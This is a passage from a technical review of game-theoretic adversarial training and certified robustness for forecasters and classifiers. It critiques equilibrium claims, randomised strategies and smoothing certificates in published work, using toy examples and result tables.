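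Such ties are rare at arbitrary weights, but minimising the worst case tends to produce them, because reducing one perturbation's damage stops helping once another does equal harm. Latorre and colleagues address this by choosing the step that takes all the worst perturbations into account. On CIFAR10, their method improved robustness faster early in training. But the standard method still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, so the counterexample undermines the usual proof more than it undermines the method's use in practice. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why the standard method did better on these networks.

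### One attack network or a fresh search

The lane-change study uses one network to alter every history, while Mądry and colleagues run a separate search for each input. If both methods are exact and have the same information and limits, the average loss under separate searches is at least as high as under the network, because each search maximizes the loss on its own input. In *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) ask how closely a network can match the separate searches.

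Haldar and Song imagine an input that moves continuously uphill on the loss and slides along the edge of the allowed region if it gets there. Nearby inputs usually end at the same peak, so the attack changes smoothly within a region of inputs and may jump at the boundary with the next region. They prove that a large enough ReLU network can approximate such a piecewise smooth rule to any accuracy, except on a small set of inputs around the jumps.

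A "large enough" network may have to be very large. For an error ε, Haldar and Song's theorem requires a number of nonzero weights that grows like ε^(−d/ω), where d is the effective dimension of the data and ω measures the smoothness of the attack. With d = 25 and ω = 1, halving the error takes 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as many weights. A network might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, or that training will find the right weights. And although Haldar and Song call their attack the best one, their proof checks conditions that identify a local maximum, so a more damaging perturbation may exist elsewhere in the allowed region.

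Forecasting also raises the question of what information the adversary has. Haldar and Song's attack takes both the input and the correct answer. This is a mild assumption in image classification, since an attacker can usually see what a picture shows. In forecasting, however, the correct answer is the future, which an attacker cannot yet observe. The lane-change adversary takes only the history as input, but a search that maximises the recorded loss also uses the future that followed.

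The one-dimensional game shows how much that knowledge is worth. Keep λ = 0.5 and set n = 0.19. At w = 5/9, no rule that reads only the history can push the cost above 0.50. A search that also knows the future can exploit the noise, and its average worst case is

((0.9 − w)² + n)/(1 − 2w²),

which is 0.81 at w = 5/9. The best weight against this search is about 0.39, with a cost of 0.65. On unaltered histories that weight has an error of 0.45, compared with 0.31 for w = 5/9. The predictor gives up accuracy to defend against an adversary with foreknowledge, which no real attacker has. When the future is noisy, then, the fresh search can be too pessimistic, while an attack network may be too weak because of its architecture or training.

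### Does a minimax solution give a Nash equilibrium?

Haldar and Song justify training two networks against each other with what they call a classical result, that the solution of a zero-sum minimax problem is a Nash equilibrium. This is true under the conditions of Sion's theorem but not in general; sin(x + y) is a counterexample.

The toy sensor is a counterexample within forecasting, with a linear predictor and squared error. If the predictor commits first, the lowest worst-case loss it can guarantee is 1, at b = 0. If the adversary commits to a report first, the predictor cancels it exactly and the loss is 0. These values differ, so there is no saddle point. The loss is convex in b, as Sion's theorem requires, but it is also convex in the altered reading, where the theorem requires it to be concave.

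The mistake has practical consequences because Haldar and Song use the claim to simplify training. Their scheme finds the best attack on the current model, retrains the model against it, and repeats until the pair reaches equilibrium. In the toy problem, if both players respond exactly, the adversary reports 1, the predictor moves to b = −1, the adversary switches to −1, the predictor moves to b = 1, and the cycle repeats. Both predictors have a worst case of 4, compared with 1 for b = 0.

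Alternating best responses may fail to converge even when the game has a unique equilibrium without randomisation and that equilibrium is robust. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple linear classifier.

Haldar and Song's main statistical theorem doesn't depend on the claim. It is about a first mover, a model that approximately minimises its worst-case loss on the sample, and it shows that the model's true worst-case loss approaches the best possible as the sample grows.

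### Forecasting against attacks that avoid detection

Anand and Pappas apply the leader-follower view directly to forecasting. Their forecaster f reads ℓ past values and predicts the next h. They choose f to solve

min over f, max over a in 𝒮, of the average of ‖f(y_past + a) − y_future‖²,

where a is the attack signal and 𝒮 is the set of attacks that do not raise the detector's alarm rate. The adversary knows the forecaster, the detector, its threshold and the recorded data. The forecaster is Spacetime, a deep state space model, which summarises the values it has read in an internal state.

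Training starts on clean data, then alternates between attacking the forecaster and fine-tuning it. Each round attacks every history in a batch, starting from a = 0 and taking gradient steps that increase the forecast error. The attack stops just before the detector's reading would pass the threshold.

This search is weaker than the formulation requires. It stops as soon as the next step would set off the alarm and does not look for a more harmful attack that is just as well hidden. The gradient is also a problem because one of the detectors measures the gap between new readings and earlier forecasts, so changing the forecaster changes which attacks go undetected. Danskin's theorem assumes a fixed set of attacks, and a gradient step that treats the attack as ordinary data leaves out this effect.

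On the electricity data, Anand and Pappas compared three kinds of adversarial training. The first uses an autoencoder detector, which compresses and reconstructs the readings and measures the reconstruction error. The second uses a detector that measures the prediction error. The third, the classical version, limits the size of the attack instead. They tested each resulting model on 50 histories spread over a year.

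| Limit on the attack | Error on clean data | Attack size | Error under attack | Error per unit of attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder detector | 46.36 | 634.49 | 224.86 | 0.35 |
| Attack size (classical) | 46.35 | 397.04 | 153.91 | 0.39 |
| Prediction-error detector | 46.20 | 236.09 | 107.87 | 0.46 |

All errors here are mean absolute errors. Before fine-tuning, the forecaster's error on unperturbed data was 48.18. Anand and Pappas conclude that training with the autoencoder detector gives the most robust model, about 10% better than classical training. That figure compares error per unit of attack size, which was 0.35 with the detector and 0.39 with classical training. The model trained with the autoencoder detector had the largest total error because it faced the largest attacks.

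Comparing the models by ratio is fair only if error grows in proportion to attack size. If the damage levels off as attacks grow, larger attacks will have lower ratios even against the same model, and the ratios in the table fall as the attacks get larger. Testing all three models on the same attacks would allow a fair comparison. For a first mover, the relevant number is the total error that an undetected attack can cause. That number was lowest for the prediction-error detector, at less than half the autoencoder's figure. The prediction-error detector also raised only two or three false alarms a year, compared with four or five a month.

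Anand and Pappas also compared the forecaster before and after fine-tuning on three other datasets, using the autoencoder detector. Subtracting the clean error from the error under attack shows how much error the attack added.

| Dataset | Clean error, before and after | Error under attack, before and after | Added by the attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206, 0.01274 | 0.06922, 0.06549 | 0.05716, 0.05275 |
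| River flow | 10.62, 7.35 | 12.06, 10.10 | 1.44, 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1, 366.1 | 380.3, 367.2 | 1.2, 1.1 |

Error under attack fell on all three datasets, but only the traffic results look like a clear gain in robustness, with the usual small loss of accuracy on clean data. On river flow, the attack added more error after fine-tuning than before, and the total fell only because the clean forecasts improved. On US births, the attack added almost no error before or after fine-tuning. Anand and Pappas attribute better clean accuracy on the electricity data to reduced overfitting. Extra training might also explain such gains, and fine-tuning on clean data for the same length of time would test this.

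Their theory covers a simpler case in which the worst attack needs no search. They take a Spacetime model with one encoder layer and one decoder layer, and assume its nonlinear parts leave their inputs unchanged. The forecast is then Hu, where u is the history and H is a matrix. Adding a perturbation e changes the forecast by He, so

max over ‖e‖ ≤ 1 of ‖He‖ = σ_max(H),

the largest singular value of H, which is the most that H can stretch any vector. The corresponding singular vector is the worst perturbation. The formula measures how far the attack moves the forecast from the clean forecast. The error against the true future can be at most the clean error plus this amount.

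Fragility comes from the entries of H, which contain powers of the matrices that update the model's internal state, up to the length of the history and the forecast. If an update multiplies some part of the state by 1.05, an early disturbance grows about 60-fold over 84 hourly readings, while a factor of 0.95 shrinks it to just over 1% of its size. In tests on a noisy sine wave with simplified linear predictors, Anand and Pappas found that attack error rose with the length of the history and with the forecast horizon, as the analysis suggests for unstable models. A designer can make a linear forecaster less fragile by keeping its updates stable. But the formula applies to attacks of limited size, and a stealthy attack can be much larger if the detector misses it.

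## The case for randomised predictors and adversaries

The toy sensor game has no equilibrium between fixed strategies, because the adversary always gains by switching its report once the predictor has cancelled it. The adversary can end this chase by tossing a coin. If it reports 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average loss for a correction b is

½(1 + b)² + ½(1 − b)² = 1 + b²,

so the predictor does best with b = 0. Against b = 0 no report costs more than 1, so the adversary can't gain by changing either. The game now has an equilibrium, with value 1.

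A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's possible strategies, such as a coin toss between two of them. Supporters of randomisation argue that training should aim for an equilibrium in mixed strategies, because one exists under mild conditions even when there is no equilibrium in fixed strategies. The predictor, the adversary or both would then randomise.

### From weights to distributions

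Sion's theorem requires a convex-concave cost and compact, convex sets of choices. A game between two networks can meet the compactness condition, since an engineer can bound the weights. J is also continuous if the networks use continuous activation functions and the controller's plan changes continuously with the forecast.

Even a tiny network's loss can be non-convex in its weights. Suppose the forecast is ŷ = a·b·s, where a and b are weights, and the future equals the history s. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both forecast perfectly, but their average (0, 0) always forecasts zero.

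Irving Glicksberg's theorem from the early 1950s does not need convexity. If both sets of strategies are compact and the cost is continuous, an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists. To see why, let the predictor draw its weights from a distribution μ and the adversary draw its own from ν, independently. The average cost is

J̄(μ, ν) = average of J(θ, φ) over θ drawn from μ and φ drawn from ν.

This cost is linear in μ and in ν, because mixing two distributions half and half also averages their costs. A linear function is both convex and concave, so the cost is convex in the distribution over weights, though it was not convex in the weights themselves.

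An early argument in AI alignment research used a related theorem by Shizuo Kakutani and let only the adversary randomise. The learner picks weights from a convex, compact set, and the adversary responds with a distribution over examples that varies continuously with those weights. If the loss is convex in the weights, some weights are optimal for the distribution the adversary chooses in response to them. Other weights may still perform better, because the adversary might respond to them with easier examples. The argument doesn't apply to neural networks, for the same reason that Sion's theorem doesn't.

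### Why results on classifiers differ

Most research on equilibria in adversarial learning concerns classification. Its results seem to conflict, but the papers give the adversary different powers and costs.

*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and email senders, in which neither side randomises. Both move at once and know each other's cost functions, which need not be exact opposites because a spammer wants to profit rather than to make the filter fail. The senders alter the features that the filter reads and incur a penalty that grows with the size of the change. An equilibrium exists if each player's loss is convex and smooth, the penalties on model weights and altered data are strongly convex, and both players' sets of choices are convex and compact.

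Brückner and colleagues also give conditions for the equilibrium to be unique. If there were several and the players aimed for different ones, both could incur very high costs. This problem does not arise for global equilibria of a zero-sum game. If (θ, φ) and (θ′, φ′) are both saddle points, then

J(θ, φ′) ≤ J(θ, φ) ≤ J(θ′, φ) ≤ J(θ′, φ′) ≤ J(θ, φ′).

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. The predictor can therefore use either θ or θ′ without knowing which equilibrium the adversary is playing, though this isn't guaranteed for local equilibria.

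In the zero-sum game over histories, the same existence conditions would require J to be concave in the adversary's choice. Squared error makes this condition harder to meet, and the perturbation penalty makes it easier. In the one-dimensional game, the second derivative of J with respect to v is 2w² − 2λ, so J is concave in v whenever |w| ≤ √λ, which is about 0.707 for λ = 0.5. Restricting the predictor to that range and bounding v satisfies the conditions of Sion's theorem and keeps the saddle point at w = 5/9, but it excludes w = 0.9, the best weight on clean data.

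In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) extend the spam game by having each player choose the parameters of a distribution from which its strategy is drawn. They argue that an attacker unsure which classifier it faces must alter its samples more to evade detection as often. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malware, they report a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even against attacks they had not anticipated in the design.

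An equilibrium still isn't guaranteed in their game. They require each player's expected cost to be continuous, and quasi-convex in that player's own parameters, meaning that no point on the line between two choices has a higher expected cost than the worse of the two. The expected cost is linear in a distribution but may not be linear in the parameters that describe it. Suppose the toy adversary picks a centre m between −0.9 and 0.9 and adds uniform noise of up to 0.1. The average loss is (m + b)² plus a constant. The predictor still minimises it by setting b = −m, and the adversary still maximises it by moving m as far from −b as possible, so there is no equilibrium. The coin toss allows an equilibrium because the adversary can put weight on two distant reports and none on those between them.

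#### Penalties and counted errors

Without randomisation, a penalty on the adversary can remove an equilibrium. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study classifiers whose loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The adversary knows the classifier and the true labels, can move each input a limited distance, and is penalised for either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them. It therefore moves only the inputs that it can push to or across the decision boundary. This clears one class's inputs from a strip beside the boundary, so the classifier does better by assigning the strip to the other class. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the two players never reach an equilibrium.

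Without the penalty, an equilibrium can exist. In an example with two bell-shaped classes, the adversary pushes every input towards the boundary, even those that can't reach it, and the best boundary stays where it was. Pinot and colleagues consider this equilibrium pathological because it relies on the adversary making useless changes, which it can do without penalty. Their non-existence theorem does not extend to squared error, since the one-dimensional squared-error game has a penalty and still has a saddle point for every positive λ.

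They also prove that, for any single classifier h₁, some mixture of h₁ and a second classifier has a lower worst-case loss. The second classifier is the best response to the optimal attack on h₁, and the mixture picks one of the two at random for each input. An attack on one tends to fail on the other. The proof assumes that the adversary does not randomise, and the paper leaves open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise.

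On CIFAR10, their mixture classified 53% of images correctly under the strongest version of one attack, compared with 35% for a single adversarially trained classifier. The gain is probably overstated, because the attack seems not to have found the worst perturbations for the mixture. The mixture used its adversarially trained member 80% of the time. If that member is as robust as the single classifier, an attack aimed at it alone would reduce its accuracy to 35%. The mixture would then score at most 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 100% = 48%, even if its other member made no mistakes.

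Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both players randomise in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Their adversary can move each input by up to ε without penalty. If the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input (it may jump up at a point, but not down), the order of play does not affect the value. There is always a pair of mixed strategies as close to equilibrium as desired. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is finite, or if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights.

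They illustrate this with inputs on a line. Half the data has label −1 and sits at 0, and the rest has label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that outputs +1 only to the left of −½ and one that outputs +1 only to the right of ½. The adversary can make either one wrong on every input, but choosing between them at random lowers the error rate to 3/4, because an input moved from 0 to one side fools only one of them. If the adversary also picks the side at random, neither player can gain by changing strategy. But this equilibrium depends on the defender having only those two classifiers. A classifier that always outputs −1 would be wrong only half the time, without randomisation.

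Meunier and colleagues also prove that randomising gives the adversary no extra power once the defender has committed to a single classifier or a known mixture of classifiers, because the adversary can choose the most damaging change for each input. Randomising matters only when the adversary has to choose without knowing what the defender will do.

Some games have an equilibrium in which neither player needs to randomise. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, hold the classifier fixed and let both players add a bounded perturbation to its input at the same time. The attacker can tailor its perturbation to each input, while the defender must choose without seeing the input. They assume the decision boundary is flat near every data point. The attacker's best move is then a full-length step straight towards the boundary, whatever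 the defender does. The defender's best response is the perturbation that protects the most inputs against this attack. If several protect equally many, the defender can pick among them at random, which Pal and Vidal describe as randomised smoothing, but they note that any one of them works just as well.

The toy sensor differs because errors in either direction increase the predictor's loss, so the adversary's best report depends on how the predictor corrects it. Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier game also has an equilibrium in fixed strategies.

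### Whether a forecaster should randomise

Classification results give a misleading impression of what a forecaster gains by randomising. Suppose the predictor receives an altered history and draws its forecast ŷ at random, with mean m. For any future y,

average of ‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖m − y‖² + average of ‖ŷ − m‖².

The last term is the variance of the forecast, which is never negative, so a predictor that outputs the mean instead does at least as well for every history, perturbation and future. Under squared error, randomising therefore gives no advantage to a predictor that can represent the mean.

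In the toy sensor game, alternating best responses produced the corrections −1 and 1, each with a worst-case loss of 4. Picking one at random lowers the worst-case expected loss to 2, but using their average, b = 0, lowers it to 1.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model suffices if the loss and the set of models are convex. They consider this result of limited use in classification, because no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors under attack. In forecasting, however, the engineer may care about squared error itself, which is convex.

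Control costs can change this conclusion. If a controller brakes only when the forecast crosses a lane marking, the cost jumps at that point, so it is not convex in the forecast. Randomising might then help, as it does in classification, provided the adversary cannot learn each draw before it acts. If the engineer draws one model at installation and keeps it, the adversary faces a deterministic predictor again once it finds out which model was drawn.

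For pure forecast error, the argument for randomising applies mainly to the adversary. The adversary's mixed strategy shows that the predictor cannot improve its worst case, but does not change the predictor's target. In the toy sensor game, b = 0 is both the equilibrium strategy and the first mover's best choice.

### One network in place of a mixture

Engineers rarely want to store a distribution over networks. Gidel and colleagues prove that in some games one larger network can replace a mixture of smaller ones. They call the result a limited-capacity minimax theorem because each player's guarantee holds only against opponents with smaller networks.

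The proof has three steps. It begins by allowing each player to combine its networks, either by averaging the functions that they compute or by choosing among the distributions that they generate. Sion's theorem then gives an equilibrium if the cost is convex-concave in those functions and distributions. Next comes a proof that a finite combination gets within ε of this equilibrium. The number of networks needed is at most

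K = (4D²p/ε²) ln(6RL/ε²),

where p is the number of weights in each network, R bounds their size, L limits how fast the cost changes with them, and D is the most that the player can change the cost by switching networks. Finally, a wide network can contain K small ones side by side. If it averages their outputs, it needs Kp weights. If it has to choose among them at random, it also needs a random number as input and a few extra units to turn that number into a choice.

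The resulting pair of networks is within about ε of equilibrium against smaller opponents. If each network has p weights, the opponents can have roughly ε√p weights, ignoring constants, a logarithm and an error term that shrinks as R grows. The theorem does not cover opponents as large as the networks themselves. Limiting opponents with 1,000 weights to a gain of 0.1 would take about (1,000/0.1)² = 100 million weights per network, and halving the permitted gain would quadruple that number.

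The game over histories partly fits this framework. An adversary network determines a joint distribution of true histories, altered histories and futures. The forecast error and the perturbation penalty are both linear in that distribution, and squared error is convex in the function that the predictor computes. These properties are enough for the first step if the sets of functions and distributions are compact. But the full theorem also assumes that the loss is linear in each player's model when the other is fixed, and squared error is not linear in the predictor's. The theorem's construction for random choices also covers only networks whose sole input is a single random number, while this adversary must take a history as input too.

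### Existence on paper and the weights that training returns

Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium between distributions over weights. But training usually returns a single pair of weights, which need not be an equilibrium even when the theorem's conditions hold. This is the main objection to justifying adversarial training with existence theorems.

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example from outside forecasting. Two copies of a model that handles images and text play a zero-sum game. The Challenger writes a true claim about an image and a slightly edited false one, and the Solver judges both. The researchers use Glicksberg's theorem to prove that a mixed equilibrium exists, and conclude that the framework is stable. Their algorithm returns one set of weights for each player.

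The proof also includes the claim that the value is the same whichever player chooses its weights first. Glicksberg's theorem establishes this for distributions over weights but not for single sets of weights. In the toy sensor game, which is continuous and has compact sets of choices, changing who chooses first changes the value from 1 to 0. Qiu and colleagues say that weight decay and gradient clipping keep the weights in a compact set in practice. But weight decay only pulls weights towards zero, and gradient clipping limits the size of each step, not the total distance over many steps. An explicit bound on the weights would satisfy the theorem's compactness condition.

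The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee stable training, because alternating best responses can cycle. In the experiments, the Solver's accuracy settled at about 65% by step 2,000, so neither player had collapsed by then, but either might still fail against a newly trained opponent.

One reply to the objection is to train a small mixture. For a fixed list of L classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts the probability of using each one. After T steps, the worst-case loss of the best mixture found is within

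2δ + 2M√L/√T

of the lowest possible, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in computing the adversary's best response. With four classifiers and M = 1, it takes 10,000 steps to bring the second term down to 0.04. Each step needs a nearly optimal attack, which is NP-hard to find in general.

They also trained the classifiers themselves on CIFAR10, alternating between updates to the networks and to the probabilities. Their mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single network with standard adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setup and say that precise conclusions are difficult because the experiments take so much computation.

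*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts the infinite game to a finite set of known attacks and defences. Each pairing of an attack with a defence has one entry in a table of losses, and linear programming finds the equilibrium probabilities in polynomial time. The equilibrium applies only to the attacks and defences in the table, and a new attack could do more damage than any of those listed.

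With squared error, averaging the forecasts of an ensemble's members is better than drawing one member at random, for the reason given above. The probabilities from a mixture algorithm can serve as the weights. Averaging keeps the predictor deterministic but requires running every member for each forecast.

A single network with a random input is a more compact way to randomise the adversary. In the toy sensor game, the network could take a number z drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and report 1 if z is above 0.01, −1 if z is below −0.01, and 100z in between. It would then make one of the two extreme reports 99% of the time.

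Gidel and colleagues tested this idea on a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides an army among battlefields, with three battlefields. They used gradient descent-ascent to train both players, which were small networks that turned random numbers into allocations. Averaged over 40 runs, the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response fell during training, and the networks learned to avoid easily beaten allocations such as an even split.

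That is direct evidence that one pair of weights can come close to a mixed equilibrium, but the game has a simple objective and very few choices. The lane-change adversary maps each history to a single altered history, so it would need an extra random input to play a mixed strategy of this kind. Qiu and colleagues' players already sample their text at random, but one such network may not be able to produce the distributions that an equilibrium requires.

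## The case for bounding the worst-case error without an equilibrium

An engineer about to install a predictor wants to know how large its error can become when the history is wrong. An equilibrium implies an upper bound on that error, but a proof about the finished predictor can also supply one. The proof holds even if the adversary in training stopped at a poor stationary point, or if there was no adversary. Researchers call such a bound a certificate. It may overstate the worst error but cannot understate it, whereas a test against an attack can.

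### Making the search for the worst perturbation exact

Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use almost the same penalty as the lane-change game. With g(θ, s′) again standing for the loss on an altered history, the method computes, for each recorded history s,

φ(θ; s) = max over s′ of [ g(θ, s′) − λ‖s′ − s‖² ].

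If g includes the control cost and λ equals λ_a, this is the game cost J for one history against the best possible adversary, apart from a term neither player can change. Sinha and colleagues run a new search for each example instead of training an attack network.

Such a search normally carries no guarantee, because the loss can have many peaks. A heavy enough penalty removes all but one of them. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the history moves. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty term curves downwards by 2λ. If 2λ exceeds L, the difference is strongly concave: it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. It then has a single peak, and gradient ascent closes in on it at a steady rate. (Sinha and colleagues require a penalty weight above L, because they assume only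 that the penalty's curvature is at least 1.)

In the one-dimensional game, the squared error of the forecast ws′ has curvature 2w² in s′, so the condition is λ > w². If e is the error on the unaltered history, the peak is

φ = λe²/(λ − w²).

For w = 0.9, the squared error is 5.3 times its clean value with a penalty of 1, but only 1.09 times with a penalty of 10. The search is reliable in both cases, but the adversary can do little harm under the heavier penalty.

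When the search finds the exact worst perturbation, Danskin's theorem lets each training step treat it as ordinary data. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then approaches a stationary point of the penalised worst-case loss at the same rate as ordinary training does for the ordinary loss. Their implementation took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

### From a penalty to a bound

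The same penalty gives a bound over whole distributions of histories. Here the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average of ‖s′ − s‖² over all ways of turning one into the other by moving probability from s to s′. Sinha and colleagues treat any change to the correct answer as infinitely large, so in forecasting the adversary could change the histories but not the futures. A distance of 0.04 allows a root-mean-square change of 0.2, so the adversary can change every history by 0.2, or change 1% of them by 2 and leave the rest alone.

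For every distribution within distance ρ of the original, the average loss is at most

λρ + average of φ(θ; s) over the unaltered histories.

The loss on an altered history is at most φ plus the penalty for moving it, and the penalties average at most λρ. Any λ therefore gives a valid bound, and Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem to show that the lowest of these bounds equals the true worst case.

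For the weight w = 0.9, with noise variance n = 0.19 and budget ρ = 0.04, the average squared error on clean data is 0.19. The bound is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 with λ = 1 and falls to 0.379, the exact worst case, with λ = 2.77. This weight belonged to no equilibrium at λ = 0.5, where the adversary could raise the penalized loss without limit. It still has a finite certified error for every budget ρ, because the λ in the certificate can differ from the λ used in training.

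A predictor's designer has only a sample of histories, not the full distribution. For bounded losses, Sinha and colleagues account for this by adding a term to their bound that shrinks as the sample grows. The bound then holds with high probability for all weights, budgets and penalties at once, so the weights don't have to be an equilibrium of any game. But they concede that the extra term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it when they plot their certificate against measured worst-case losses. An engineer can validly omit the term by bounding the loss on a fixed set of test histories, but the bound then covers only those histories and alterations of them.

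### Networks outside the theorem

ReLU networks break the smoothness condition. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and no finite L exists. Raising the penalty λ does not help. For example, |x| − λx² has two peaks, at x = 1/(2λ) and x = −1/(2λ), however large λ is. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation within fixed limits is NP-hard for some ReLU networks. The formula for the bound still holds, but nobody can be sure they have computed φ correctly, because a search that misses the worst perturbation gives a value that is too low.

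They recommend smooth activations, such as the exponential linear unit. These would not be enough in the lane-change game, because the control cost also has kinks where an action reaches its limit.

Even for a smooth network, someone has to find L, and the available formula multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a vector. If each of six layers can double a vector's length, the product is 64, and for squared error the resulting estimate of L is at least 2 × 64² = 8,192. The true curvature may be far smaller. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be too loose to be useful for deep networks, and that a penalty chosen to satisfy them may give little or no robustness. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they fixed the penalty without ensuring that the condition held. Their method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible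 attacks but did worse against large ones.

### Averaging over noisy histories

Randomised smoothing needs no estimate of L and works with ReLU networks. It makes many copies of the history, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the predictor on all of them and combines the forecasts. Unlike a randomised strategy that draws one forecast, it averages the randomness out.

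An attack on the history moves the centre of this cloud of copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the predictor reads mostly the same inputs as before. More exactly, if some outcome has probability p before a move of length R, its probability afterwards is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

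Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, brought the method to forecasters that output a probability distribution. They measure how far the forecast moves by a Wasserstein distance with cost |x − x′| in place of its square. For single numbers this equals the average gap between the quantiles of the two distributions. They prove that, for a small perturbation, the smoothed forecast moves by at most the length of the perturbation times

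(1/σ) ∫ ϕ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr,

where G is the cumulative distribution of the smoothed forecast and ϕ is the standard normal density. If the forecast is itself normal with standard deviation τ, the integral equals τ and the factor is τ/σ. An electricity forecast with a standard deviation of 10 units, smoothed with noise of 2 units, therefore moves by at most about 5 units per unit of perturbation.

On DeepAR, a widely used recurrent forecaster, smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and heavy attacks but sometimes raised it slightly under light ones. Training on noisy histories helped at every attack size, and combining it with smoothing sometimes did best under heavy attack. Noise training also tended to improve accuracy on clean data, so it can be a stronger baseline than the lane-change results suggest.

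In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022), Liu, Park and colleagues extended smoothing to several series at once. Their attacker leaves the target series alone and alters related ones. They prove that, for d series, a perturbation δ of any size changes the forecast's cumulative probabilities by at most √d‖δ‖/σ.

Probabilities can't change by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out once ‖δ‖ reaches σ/√d. With ten series and σ = 0.5, that happens at ‖δ‖ = 0.158. The overlap of the two clouds gives a tighter bound, 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1, which is about 0.13 at the same point. Neither bound limits the error, because a small probability can move to a very distant value.

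Liu and colleagues also trained a forecaster against a network that generates perturbations. On traffic data, they measured a loss based on forecast quantiles both without an attack and under the heaviest deterministic attack.

| Defence | No attack | Heaviest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.464 |
| Noise training | 0.157 | 0.406 |
| Noise training and smoothing | 0.153 | 0.424 |
| Training against an adversary network | 0.184 | 0.197 |

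Smoothing provides a certificate, but it made the forecaster slightly worse under this attack than noise training alone. Training against the adversary network gave by far the best protection, but it offers no assurance against attacks that Liu and colleagues did not try.

### Certified paths for pedestrians

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) certifies a region around each forecast position. The predictors use nine past positions of a pedestrian to forecast the next twelve, which cover 4.8 seconds. If the smoothed forecast is the median of the noisy forecasts for each coordinate, it stays between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of those forecasts under any perturbation up to length R. With R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

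Using the mean gives much wider bounds than using the median. The formula for the mean requires a lowest and highest possible forecast, so Bahari and colleagues clamp each coordinate to the range that the predictor produced on its training data. Suppose that range is 0 to 10 metres and every noisy copy gives exactly 5. With the same R and σ, the certified interval for the mean still runs from 3.1 to 6.9 metres, while the interval for the median has zero width. Bahari and colleagues also filter the noisy histories before prediction, which cut the half-width of the region from 1.20 to 0.78 metres at an equal final error of 1.2 metres.

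The results for three predictors, with final errors in metres, were as follows.

| Predictor | Final error, original | Final error, smoothed | Certified final error | Collision rate, smoothed | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy by 2% to 8%. The most accurate predictor had the largest certified error, which agrees with the results of attacks on vehicle predictors. The certified collision rate counts every case in which a neighbour is inside the certified region, so it is much higher than the collision rate of the forecasts themselves.

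Bahari and colleagues used 100 noisy copies, which took less than 0.1 seconds per forecast on one graphics card. That is fast enough for a moving car, but the theorem applies to exact percentiles, and the algorithm estimates its bounds from the samples. With 100 samples, an estimate of the 69th percentile can easily be five percentage points off, and the algorithm adds no margin for this error.

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does add such a margin. It calls a forecast safe if it lies within a chosen distance of the true path, and estimates a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy produces a safe forecast. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). One version checks the best of 20 forecasts and the other checks all possible forecasts.

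For the best of 20 forecasts, the change in accuracy depended on the predictor. As σ rose to 1.0 metre, the average error of Trajectron++ fell from 0.29 to 0.26 metres, while that of MemoNet rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres. Zhang and colleagues think the gains come from grouping similar forecasts before choosing among them.

When certifying all possible forecasts, they used selected examples. In one scene outside a hotel, with a safety distance of 2 metres, Trajectron++ and MID had a certified radius of 0.73, while AgentFormer and MemoNet had none. At 4 metres, AgentFormer reached 0.48 and MemoNet 0.38. A radius of 0.73 is the most that 1,000 samples can certify at this noise level, so Trajectron++ and MID may be robust to larger perturbations.

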